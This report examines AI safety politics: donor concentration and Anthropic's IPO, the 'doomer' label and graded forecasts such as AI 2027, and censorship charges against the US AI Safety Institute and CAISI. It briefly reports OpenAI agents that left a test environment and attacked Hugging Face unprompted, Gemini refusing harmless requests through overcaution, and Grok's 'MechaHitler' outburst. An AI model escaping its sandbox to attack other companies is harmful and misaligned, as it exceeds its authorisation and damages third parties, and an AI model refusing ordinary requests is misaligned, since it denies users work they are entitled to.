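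Supporters reply that few others would pay. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Bordelon that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. The funding record mostly supports the reply. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a 2023 fund of just over $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, four of the world's most valuable AI developers, contributed to it along with several foundations and Tallinn. Even with the philanthropists' money, the fund was only about as large as the sum Coefficient committed to one new institute in 12 days.

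This explains why one donor came to dominate, but that donor still influences what gets studied. In October 2025, Coefficient acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of the field's funding and asked others to correct its blind spots, Transformer reports. Three years after Bordelon's article, however, Congress had not passed the licensing law that his sources feared, so the money seems to have bought attention more reliably than legislation.

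### Anthropic's new donors

Anthropic, whose founders and staff include many effective altruists, sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard 2026) reports that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The founders' pledges alone are worth roughly ten times Moskovitz's estimated fortune.

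Little of this money has reached AI safety groups yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, in the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS, points out that the founders can revoke their pledges and that the shares fell below their opening price within days. Much of the money may go to malaria nets and other causes. Coefficient's shrinking share in 2026 is therefore due more to the OpenAI Foundation and to donors such as those behind Astralis, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees and says no single donor dominates its fund.

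Anthropic's staff will increase the number of donors. If they keep their pledges, Coefficient could become one large funder among several, and a group that lost its support would have somewhere else to apply. But the new donors' wealth depends on Anthropic's share price, many of them know each other, and they are likely to rely on the same few advisers. Pirate Wires (2026), a publication hostile to effective altruism, predicted in August that Coefficient and Longview would become very powerful for this reason. A fall in Anthropic's shares would shrink many donors' gifts at once, as the FTX collapse did, although nobody could demand the return of gifts from honestly earned shares.

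The change also gives critics a better argument than they had against Moskovitz. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has written that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. METR says it would refuse money from Anthropic's executives. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff when Transformer checked in March 2026. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, already accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

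A reviewer whose salary comes from the staff of the company under review has a conflict of interest, even if every donor means well. In August, critics could say that AI safety groups depended on a man who made his fortune at Facebook, and by 2028 they may be able to say that the groups depend on the company whose products they test. Within a day of the share sale, Shultz (2026) complained about the new donors' influence in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*.

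## Why are AI safety researchers called doomers, and have their predictions failed?

Some critics of AI safety research question who pays for it, while those who call the researchers doomers attack their character, implying that they expect the worst whatever the evidence. In the 2000s, people on internet forums used the word for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. The collapse never came, so the word suggested failed prophecy before anyone applied it to AI.

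Parts of the field have encouraged the name. Researchers ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Liron Shapira asked both of his guests for theirs in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* (2026), an episode of his podcast Doom Debates.

### From evidence to temperament

David Sacks made the more careful version of the charge on a podcast in May 2025. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a friendly collection of his remarks, he accepted that runaway superintelligence and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about". He objected that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was hyping them to a level "there's simply no evidence for". This is a serious argument about degree, which Amodei could answer with data. Sacks then suggested that Amodei had a hidden agenda, a claim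 that no data could disprove.

Calling someone a doomer has the same effect as calling them a greedy schemer, except that the alleged fault is gloom. Critics often make both accusations about the same person, although they are hard to reconcile, because a schemer doesn't believe his own warnings and a doomer believes them too readily.

The label also covers people who disagree with one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the oldest AI safety organisations, thinks that building superhuman AI with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Peter Singer, whose philosophy underlies much of effective altruism, writes that he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised the movement's attention to extinction. He still wants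 AI controlled, because it could do enormous harm without killing everyone.

These differences between "doomers" matter when someone says their predictions have failed, because a decade without a catastrophe is much stronger evidence against a high estimate of the risk than against a low one. If a person thinks it equally likely that the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years is negligible or 10 per cent, a quiet decade should lower their confidence in the 10 per cent estimate only from 50 per cent to about 47, because a quiet decade was likely on either view. If the higher estimate had been 90 per cent, their confidence in it should fall from 50 per cent to about 9.

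Nobody would be left to acknowledge a correct forecast of extinction, so the public record of such forecasts will contain only misses, however real the danger was. Researchers can't fairly use this as an excuse, since it would protect anyone who predicts the end of the world. It is, however, a reason to judge them on the smaller predictions they make along the way.

### Paul Ehrlich's lost wager

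The model for the failed-prediction charge is Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in Bangladesh and elsewhere killed many people that decade, but the world's death rate fell, and new varieties of wheat and rice helped India feed a growing population.

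In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity makes resources cheaper in the long run, challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

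The bet proved less than people remember. In a 2010 paper in *Ecological Economics*, Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated that Ehrlich would have won most such ten-year bets since 1900. Metal prices are also a poor measure of hunger. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature, but Simon declined because he thought the trends did not measure human welfare.

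But Ehrlich's forecast of famine failed badly, and the failure was clear because he gave a date and no conditions. He had ruled out in advance the kind of rescue that then happened. His error could also have killed people, since he endorsed a plan to withhold food aid from countries he considered beyond saving. Critics of AI safety can make a similarly strong argument that a mistaken slowdown would delay medicines and economic growth, and that the people harmed would not be the ones who had made the forecast.

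### What did they actually predict?

The following claims, among the most quotable, come from safety researchers, company heads and enthusiasts. Critics rarely distinguish between these groups. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted below, is a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win the AI race. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

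| Date | Claim | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky: powerful nanotechnology will arrive "no later than 2010" and by default kill everyone | Wrong |
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds its text generator GPT-2 over "concerns about malicious applications" | Fear not borne out: by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky: if someone builds superhuman AI in present conditions, the likeliest result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die" | Conditional and untested |
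| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives: reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" | Contains no forecast |
| March 2024 | Elon Musk: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | Mostly wrong |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" | Open |
| March 2025 | Amodei: in three to six months AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
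| May 2025 | Amodei, as Axios reported it: AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" in one to five years | Open until 2030 |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, on resigning from Anthropic: the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | Open, and a claim about a possibility |

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is the closest match to Ehrlich's. He was about 20 when he made it, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel noted in a 2022 essay on how far people should defer to Yudkowsky. The forecast is a fair reason to give less weight to his confidence, though not to his arguments.

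The other clear failures were predictions about how fast AI would advance, and most came from people selling it. *2025 in AI predictions*, a round-up on LessWrong, judged Musk's forecast mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. It also includes an enthusiast's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025, which did not happen.

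*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight of the main predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. As of mid-2026, it rated three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade.

Critics have sometimes exaggerated a claim before rejecting it. Amodei's warning about jobs concerned entry-level work, but Sacks paraphrased it as "something like 50% of white collar jobs". Amodei's own forecast about code, however, was specific, gave a date, and was wrong. He has a company to promote, and people who remember such claims are right to treat the next one with caution.

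The people called doomers have made errors in both directions, so they don't simply exaggerate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at what is now Coefficient Giving, published an estimate of when AI would transform the world. She assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, but the real figure was about 200 per cent, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Her forecast was therefore too slow. Forecasters surveyed about 2025 expected too much from AI on a programming test, but predicted only about half of the revenue that the leading companies earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* includes the judgement that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their minds much because of the overshoot.

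Neither the failed forecasts nor the successful ones about the speed of AI progress test the field's main claim, that AI could escape human control. AI could advance quickly, as predicted, and still remain under control.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, a fictional company automates its own programming and then its research in 2027, and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the AI kills almost everybody by about 2030. Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and so is hardly neutral, praised a 2021 forecast of his in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That forecast came close on many points, but it predicted American limits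 on chip exports about two years later than they came and expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive.

The title makes the scenario look more certain than its writers intended. Eli Lifland, another of them, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted it to be as plausible as a story with that much detail could be. Its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, meaning he thought a later date was as likely as an earlier one. Alexander's announcement included the line "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

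Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A score of 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65, with a range of 0.58 to 0.66 depending on how the group averaged the categories. The fifteen individual predictions had a mean score of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the group thought this weighting made its predictions look more accurate than they were.

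- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months late.
- AI sped up AI research by less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start of 2025.
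- The fictional leader was three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The real gap among the top American companies was nought to two.

The scenario was also too optimistic in predicting that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as the chatbot outbursts of 2023 and 2024. That year, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler. Its authors list this as a possible miss, since users had provoked some of Grok's behavior.

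The scenario placed the takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, in 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after it was published. A score of 0.65 means progress at 65 per cent of the predicted speed, which stretches those periods to about 32 and 51 months and moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. When they made this estimate, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

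Sceptics have good replies. The AI Futures Project chose and graded the predictions itself, and it concedes that at least one was already true when it published them. The score for METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete reliably, depends on which forecast is used. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in the graph published in 2025, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a corrected trajectory from the project's model, progress ran at 104% of the predicted pace. Critics can still reasonably judge the project by the graph it published.

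The slipping dates are a bigger problem, because a forecast that moves back a year every year can never fail. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed *AI 2027* and joked about timelines "revised before the ink dried". The grades also do not cover the step that sceptics most doubt, in which automated research speeds itself up, because it lies beyond 2025. One reader pointed out on LessWrong that claims about whether an AI is aligned cannot be tested until something goes badly wrong.

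Still, few political forecasters publish numbers, grade them within a year and choose the lower average for their headline. Ehrlich defended his famine forecast for decades. Some sceptics have also made predictions that can be checked. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which considered the scenario far off, predicted that nothing "particularly scary" would happen by the end of 2027 beyond the hype of 2025, and that AI would not be meaningfully improving itself. The first prediction looks doubtful after the summer of 2026.

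### The campaign of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the label "doomer" became part of an official messaging campaign, which followed two warnings. On 8 September Coxon, a mathematician, announced his resignation in a thread that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026). He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed that its researchers believe AI could kill everyone.

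Much of the coverage left out Coxon's distinction between current models and the systems he feared, which would improve themselves faster than anyone could supervise. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not clever enough to outwit people, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Mint reported that he left two months before any of his shares vested, which makes it hard to claim that he was marketing Anthropic.

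A few days later Amodei published an essay that described AI's benefits as well as its dangers and called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk broadly agreed. Trump did not, and on 14 September he told a technology conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reproduces a post in which he said the people warning about AI were the same ones who had said climate change would end the world, and added, "That HOAX never worked out for them."

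This is the simplest version of the charge that past predictions have failed, and it is wrong on two counts. Musk and Altman did not become known for forecasting climate disaster, and scientific forecasts of warming have done well. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found in 2020 that 10 of 17 published projections matched later measurements, and that 14 did once they accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

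By 15 September the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X over a picture of Trump saluting. That day Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Singer thinks this was the first public suggestion that effective altruism lay behind Amodei's appeal. He suggests it was motivated by Anthropic's refusal in February to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without a human decision. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military. By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a coordinated effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

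On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) revealed a memo that had begun circulating inside the White House that week. The memo claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network, and it listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without directly tying any of them to Amodei. Both siblings have distanced themselves from the movement. Singer, whom the memo also named, says it brings up his most controversial opinions on unrelated subjects.

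A Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote the memo, according to Curi and Caputo. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which makes the government sound responsible for it. Nobody has shown that the White House commissioned it, although White House staff were passing it around and the Pentagon was making similar claims in public.

The memo also describes effective altruism inaccurately. Singer cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identify with the movement. In it, 61 per cent would put the movement's resources into present suffering among humans and animals, while 35 per cent would put them into long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He adds that concern about AI has since grown.

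But effective altruists did give their opponents plenty of material. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, notes that about 70 per cent of the movement leans left, that its members are mostly young, white, male and highly educated, and that some have argued for open borders. *What Is Effective Altruism*, a hostile essay published in The Dossier the same month, calls the movement a "secular cult" known for "apocalyptic prophecies". It cites a 2015 article co-written by Amanda Askell, now at Anthropic, which argued that killing wild predators could reduce animal suffering.

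*Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leader carried by Hindustan Times, makes the fairer version of the complaint. It argues that effective altruists treat ethics as an optimisation problem and so give too little weight to duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family. Voters may reasonably care about this when people with such priorities propose to restrict a technology, but it has no bearing on whether an AI agent can break out of a test. The leader adds that critics find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball".

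The attacks continued through the autumn. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", the Daily Caller wrote of an "AI Doomsday Cartel", and Sacks repeated his charge of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In November, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misunderstand them, and that the movement should explain them better.

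### After the break-ins

The campaign began soon after an incident that weakened its main argument, that safety researchers' gloom is baseless. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, two months before Trump called the danger a hoax. The Economist's editors observe that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that effective altruists described on their blogs years ago.

The administration has had to deal with the same incidents. International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026) reports that in November Trump's AI task force, with Michael as vice chair, met to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Two months earlier, Michael had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian. The two positions are logically compatible but awkward to hold together in public.

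The range of people giving warnings has also widened. A label for an odd subculture does not fit Musk and Altman well, and it fits Shapira's two guests, Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, even less. Brendan helped build the Tea Party movement and ran John Cornyn's Senate campaign, and Randan, his wife, worked under Trump's first education secretary. They now campaign among Republicans and church leaders for limits on AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), claimed in October that the attacks were bringing "diminishing returns". He has warned about AI for years and wants this to be true, but Forlini also reported that public worry had grown since the campaign began. The incidents and Coxon's resignation could explain that growth, so it does not necessarily show that the campaign failed.

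The break-ins support only some of what the so-called doomers say. They show that capable agents can leave a test environment and attack other companies without anyone telling them to, which many people would have called science fiction a few years ago. But the agents were still pursuing a testing goal that humans had set, and nobody died. A critic can accept every detail of the Hugging Face attack, treat it as a computer security problem, and still call anyone who mentions extinction a doomer. The task force's agenda of incident reports and information sharing is consistent with treating such attacks as a security problem.

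Some of the boldest claims are about the near future. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and *AI 2027* set its takeoff in the same year. If that year ends without anything worse than the incidents of 2026, opponents will be able to quote predictions with specific dates, as Ehrlich's opponents could. The conditions that the researchers attached to those predictions will be much harder to fit into a headline.

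## Can AI safety research be attacked as government censorship?

Politicians have already accused federal AI safety work of censorship. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the word when he renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the small federal body that tests AI models. He gave no example of the institute silencing anyone, and its staff had no power to do so. The charge still sounded plausible because "safety" has two meanings in AI and the institute's early programme covered both.

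### Two meanings of "safety"

AI safety researchers usually use "safety" to mean preventing catastrophes, but chatbot companies also use the word for their rules on what a product may say. A company's safety policy can cover slurs, election rumours and medical advice as well as weapons, and users often can't tell which of these concerns led a chatbot to refuse their request.

The two kinds of work also share a method. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted to give systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula, which is a central problem in alignment research. Companies later used the method to train chatbots to be helpful and to refuse some requests. The training works the same way whether raters mark down bomb instructions or a joke about a politician,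 so what a chatbot learns to refuse depends heavily on who writes the raters' guidelines. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the institute that Lutnick renamed.

Companies have made public mistakes in tuning their models. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of black and Asian people in uniform when users asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943. Google apologised and suspended the feature. It explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range made no sense, and that the model had become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests.

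The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a forceful version of the censorship argument a year earlier, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He expected people to do almost everything through AI, so he thought control over what it may say would matter more than control of social media had. As a Facebook director, he had watched moderation rules begin with material that almost nobody defends, such as child abuse images, and then spread under pressure from governments and activists. He also noted that people who feared extinction were a separate group, annoyed that campaigners about social harms had taken over their vocabulary. Andreessen opposed both groups, but his distinction weakens the censorship charge against those who feared extinction. Rules tend to spread when the same staff handle both illegal images and political opinions, and a team that only tests whether a model can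 help make a pathogen does not judge opinions.

The American AI Safety Institute worked on both security risks and the content of what models produce. President Biden's administration set it up in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. Its draft guidelines covered biological weapons and common kinds of harmful content, according to techyes. Its agreement with outside research partners encouraged them to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs (Smith, 2025), and to develop tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. None of this removed anyone's words, but it resembled the misinformation research that conservatives were already attacking.

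### The House Science Committee's letter

The first serious challenge to the institute was bipartisan and concerned scientific quality. On 14 December 2023 Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, wrote to NIST's director. Two more members from each party signed the letter, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Representative Foushee's office.

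NIST had told committee staff on 2 November, three days after Biden signed his order on AI, that it planned to fund outside groups, apparently without an open competition. The members also complained that AI safety researchers tend to cite one another and often publish without criticism from outside experts. A footnote gave a RAND report on AI and biological attacks as an example. The members didn't name the intended grantees, but *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cited two people who said RAND was one. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) noted that RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had also helped shape Biden's order.

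The members' letter to NIST was legitimate oversight. NIST had spent the money, and the letter criticised the research rather than the researchers' beliefs and asked NIST to apply its usual standards. The members' doubts about the example also proved reasonable. In fuller results that RAND published in January 2024, teams planning a mock biological attack did no better with a chatbot than with the internet alone.

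The signers did not want to close the institute. Two months later three of them, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, asked for $10 million to establish it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Representative Stevens's office. After the 2024 election, groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of others lobbied Congress to make the institute permanent. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that people close to the new administration were less enthusiastic. Senator Ted Cruz had vocally criticized the Biden order that created the institute, and JD Vance, the vice president-elect, had argued that heavy regulation would protect established companies from start-ups.

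### How the institute lost the word "safety"

In January 2025 Trump signed an order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". By March NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a *WIRED* report, lists the changes. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, and dropped the work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. It asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

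The old agreement called for scientists to look for discrimination in a model's answers, and the new one called for them to look for ideology. Both tasks involve the government in judging what a chatbot says, and ideology is harder to measure without taking a side.

When Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, on 3 June, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (US Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). He said innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards", but that CAISI would ensure their systems remained secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard's Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory.

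Lutnick's department gave CAISI a new list of tasks. The centre was to sign voluntary testing agreements with companies and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and resist burdensome regulation abroad. FedScoop concluded that the centre's primary role was more or less the same. The new list left out the work on bias and synthetic content but kept the work closest to AI safety research, although the centre's name no longer included "safety".

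On 23 July Trump signed another order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its preamble cites an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order lets federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that vendors must not build into them. Trump's officials could fairly reply that the government may choose what it buys, and that the order urges restraint in regulating models sold to the public. But companies rarely want to maintain a separate model for one customer, so a large buyer's preferences can affect everyone's chatbot. This order comes closer to government influence over what AI may say than anything the AI Safety Institute had done.

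### Is testing a model like flagging a post?

The Election Integrity Partnership, whose leaders lost much of their work at Stanford, had reported particular posts to social media platforms, whereas the government institutes test AI.

| | Election Integrity Partnership, 2020 | US and British AI institutes |
|---|---|---|
| What staff examine | Posts by members of the public | A model's answers and actions during a test |
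| What they send to companies | Posts that may break a platform's rules | Weaknesses in the model and possible fixes |
| What the company may do | Label or remove the post | Retrain the model, add a filter or delay its release |
| Who could claim censorship | The person who wrote the post | The company, or users whose lawful questions the model then refuses |
| The government's part | Introduced researchers to officials, some of whom sent in reports | Runs the tests itself |

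Most of these differences favour AI safety. A tester who finds that a model can break into a bank's network has not restricted anyone's speech. The plaintiffs who sued the misinformation researchers could not connect the researchers to any restriction of their own posts, and a chatbot user would find it even harder to show that a federal test had caused a chatbot to refuse a particular request.

AI safety filters do stop models from answering some questions, though. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on filters designed to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a test with 10,000 attempts to trick its model, the filters cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by about 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. A real increase of that size would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, some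 of them probably to students or biologists with good reasons for asking. That is a small loss in exchange for protection against a mass poisoning, but the same filter with a wider list of forbidden subjects would be a tool of censorship.

AI safety research is more exposed to the charge of government involvement than misinformation research was. Misinformation researchers could say that they were private people with their own opinions, but CAISI, the federal testing centre, is part of the government, so the First Amendment binds it directly. CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, yet the same government can hurt a company that ignores CAISI's advice. In summer 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two strongest models, and OpenAI limited access to a new model after talks with officials. Five Democratic senators called this a "black-box"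 process, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. If officials with that power suggested that a chatbot should stop discussing a vaccine or an election, they would raise the question of coercion that the Supreme Court left open in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Nobody has produced evidence that CAISI's staff have made such a suggestion.

Laws about what models produce carry the greatest risk of restricting speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Safety laws such as New York's mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and don't regulate the content of answers. A company could still argue that a required report is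 compelled speech, as X did with some success when California required it to report how it handled hate speech and disinformation.

The parallel with misinformation research is weak for catastrophe testing and much stronger for proposals that deal with persuasion, deepfakes or "harmful" answers. If a group campaigns on both as "safety", opponents can easily attack catastrophe testing by quoting the group's other proposals.

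### What Britain did

The British government separated its AI safety work from questions of speech in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had also dropped AI-driven disinformation, and that the change came days after US Vice President JD Vance called for less AI regulation at a summit in Paris. The institute kept running and added a team to study criminal uses of AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was deeply concerned about the loss of work on bias.

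The US and Britain renamed their institutes within four months of each other, and both stopped work on bias and kept the weapons tests, but the results have been very different. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that by July 2026 the British institute had much more funding than CAISI, the American one, and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on their latest models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute's interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister.

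The narrower remit may have made the British institute harder to attack, but it can't explain the gap between it and CAISI, whose remit was just as narrow. Britain put far more money into its institute from the start. The British institute also tests other countries' companies, so fewer people in London stand to lose from a bad result.

### Did government ties protect CAISI?

CAISI is the best test of whether being part of the government helps a safety organisation. Its government ties gave it advantages that no private evaluator could match, including early access to models from companies that wanted good relations with Washington. They also brought it powerful supporters. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that on 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to write the centre into law. FedScoop's *CAISI would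 benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the vote was unanimous. Less than three years earlier, Obernolte had questioned the institute's grants. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed at a hearing in July that CAISI needed more resources.

CAISI's budget has stayed small, at $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, apart from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The bill would provide $20 million a year, but Obernolte thinks the work will need closer to $100 million.

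The ties also allowed the White House to interfere with the centre's staff and publications. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he was gone within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites officials who said the department had picked someone else while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork. According to MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director would run both the centre and NIST.

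In June, White House officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented a new order on AI security. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story reprinted in the Hindustan Times, describes a struggle over who would control testing, in which OpenAI defended CAISI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish again. He argued in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that CAISI's published findings helped American developers and had exposed security flaws in Chinese models.

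Officials have a serious argument for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But that would justify withholding only some details, and CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments altogether.

In September Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the centre became CAISSI. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A month later former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this would bring the centre influence and money, while others feared that the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

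Claims of censorship played almost no part in these events. CAISI survived Lutnick's accusation with its main work intact, but later lost its independence because of a feud with one company and a contest among security officials. Government ties protected the testing, because Congress and the companies wanted somebody to do it, but left the testers with no defence against their own superiors. Private evaluators were freer, so METR and Redwood could publish their report on the Hugging Face attack in August.

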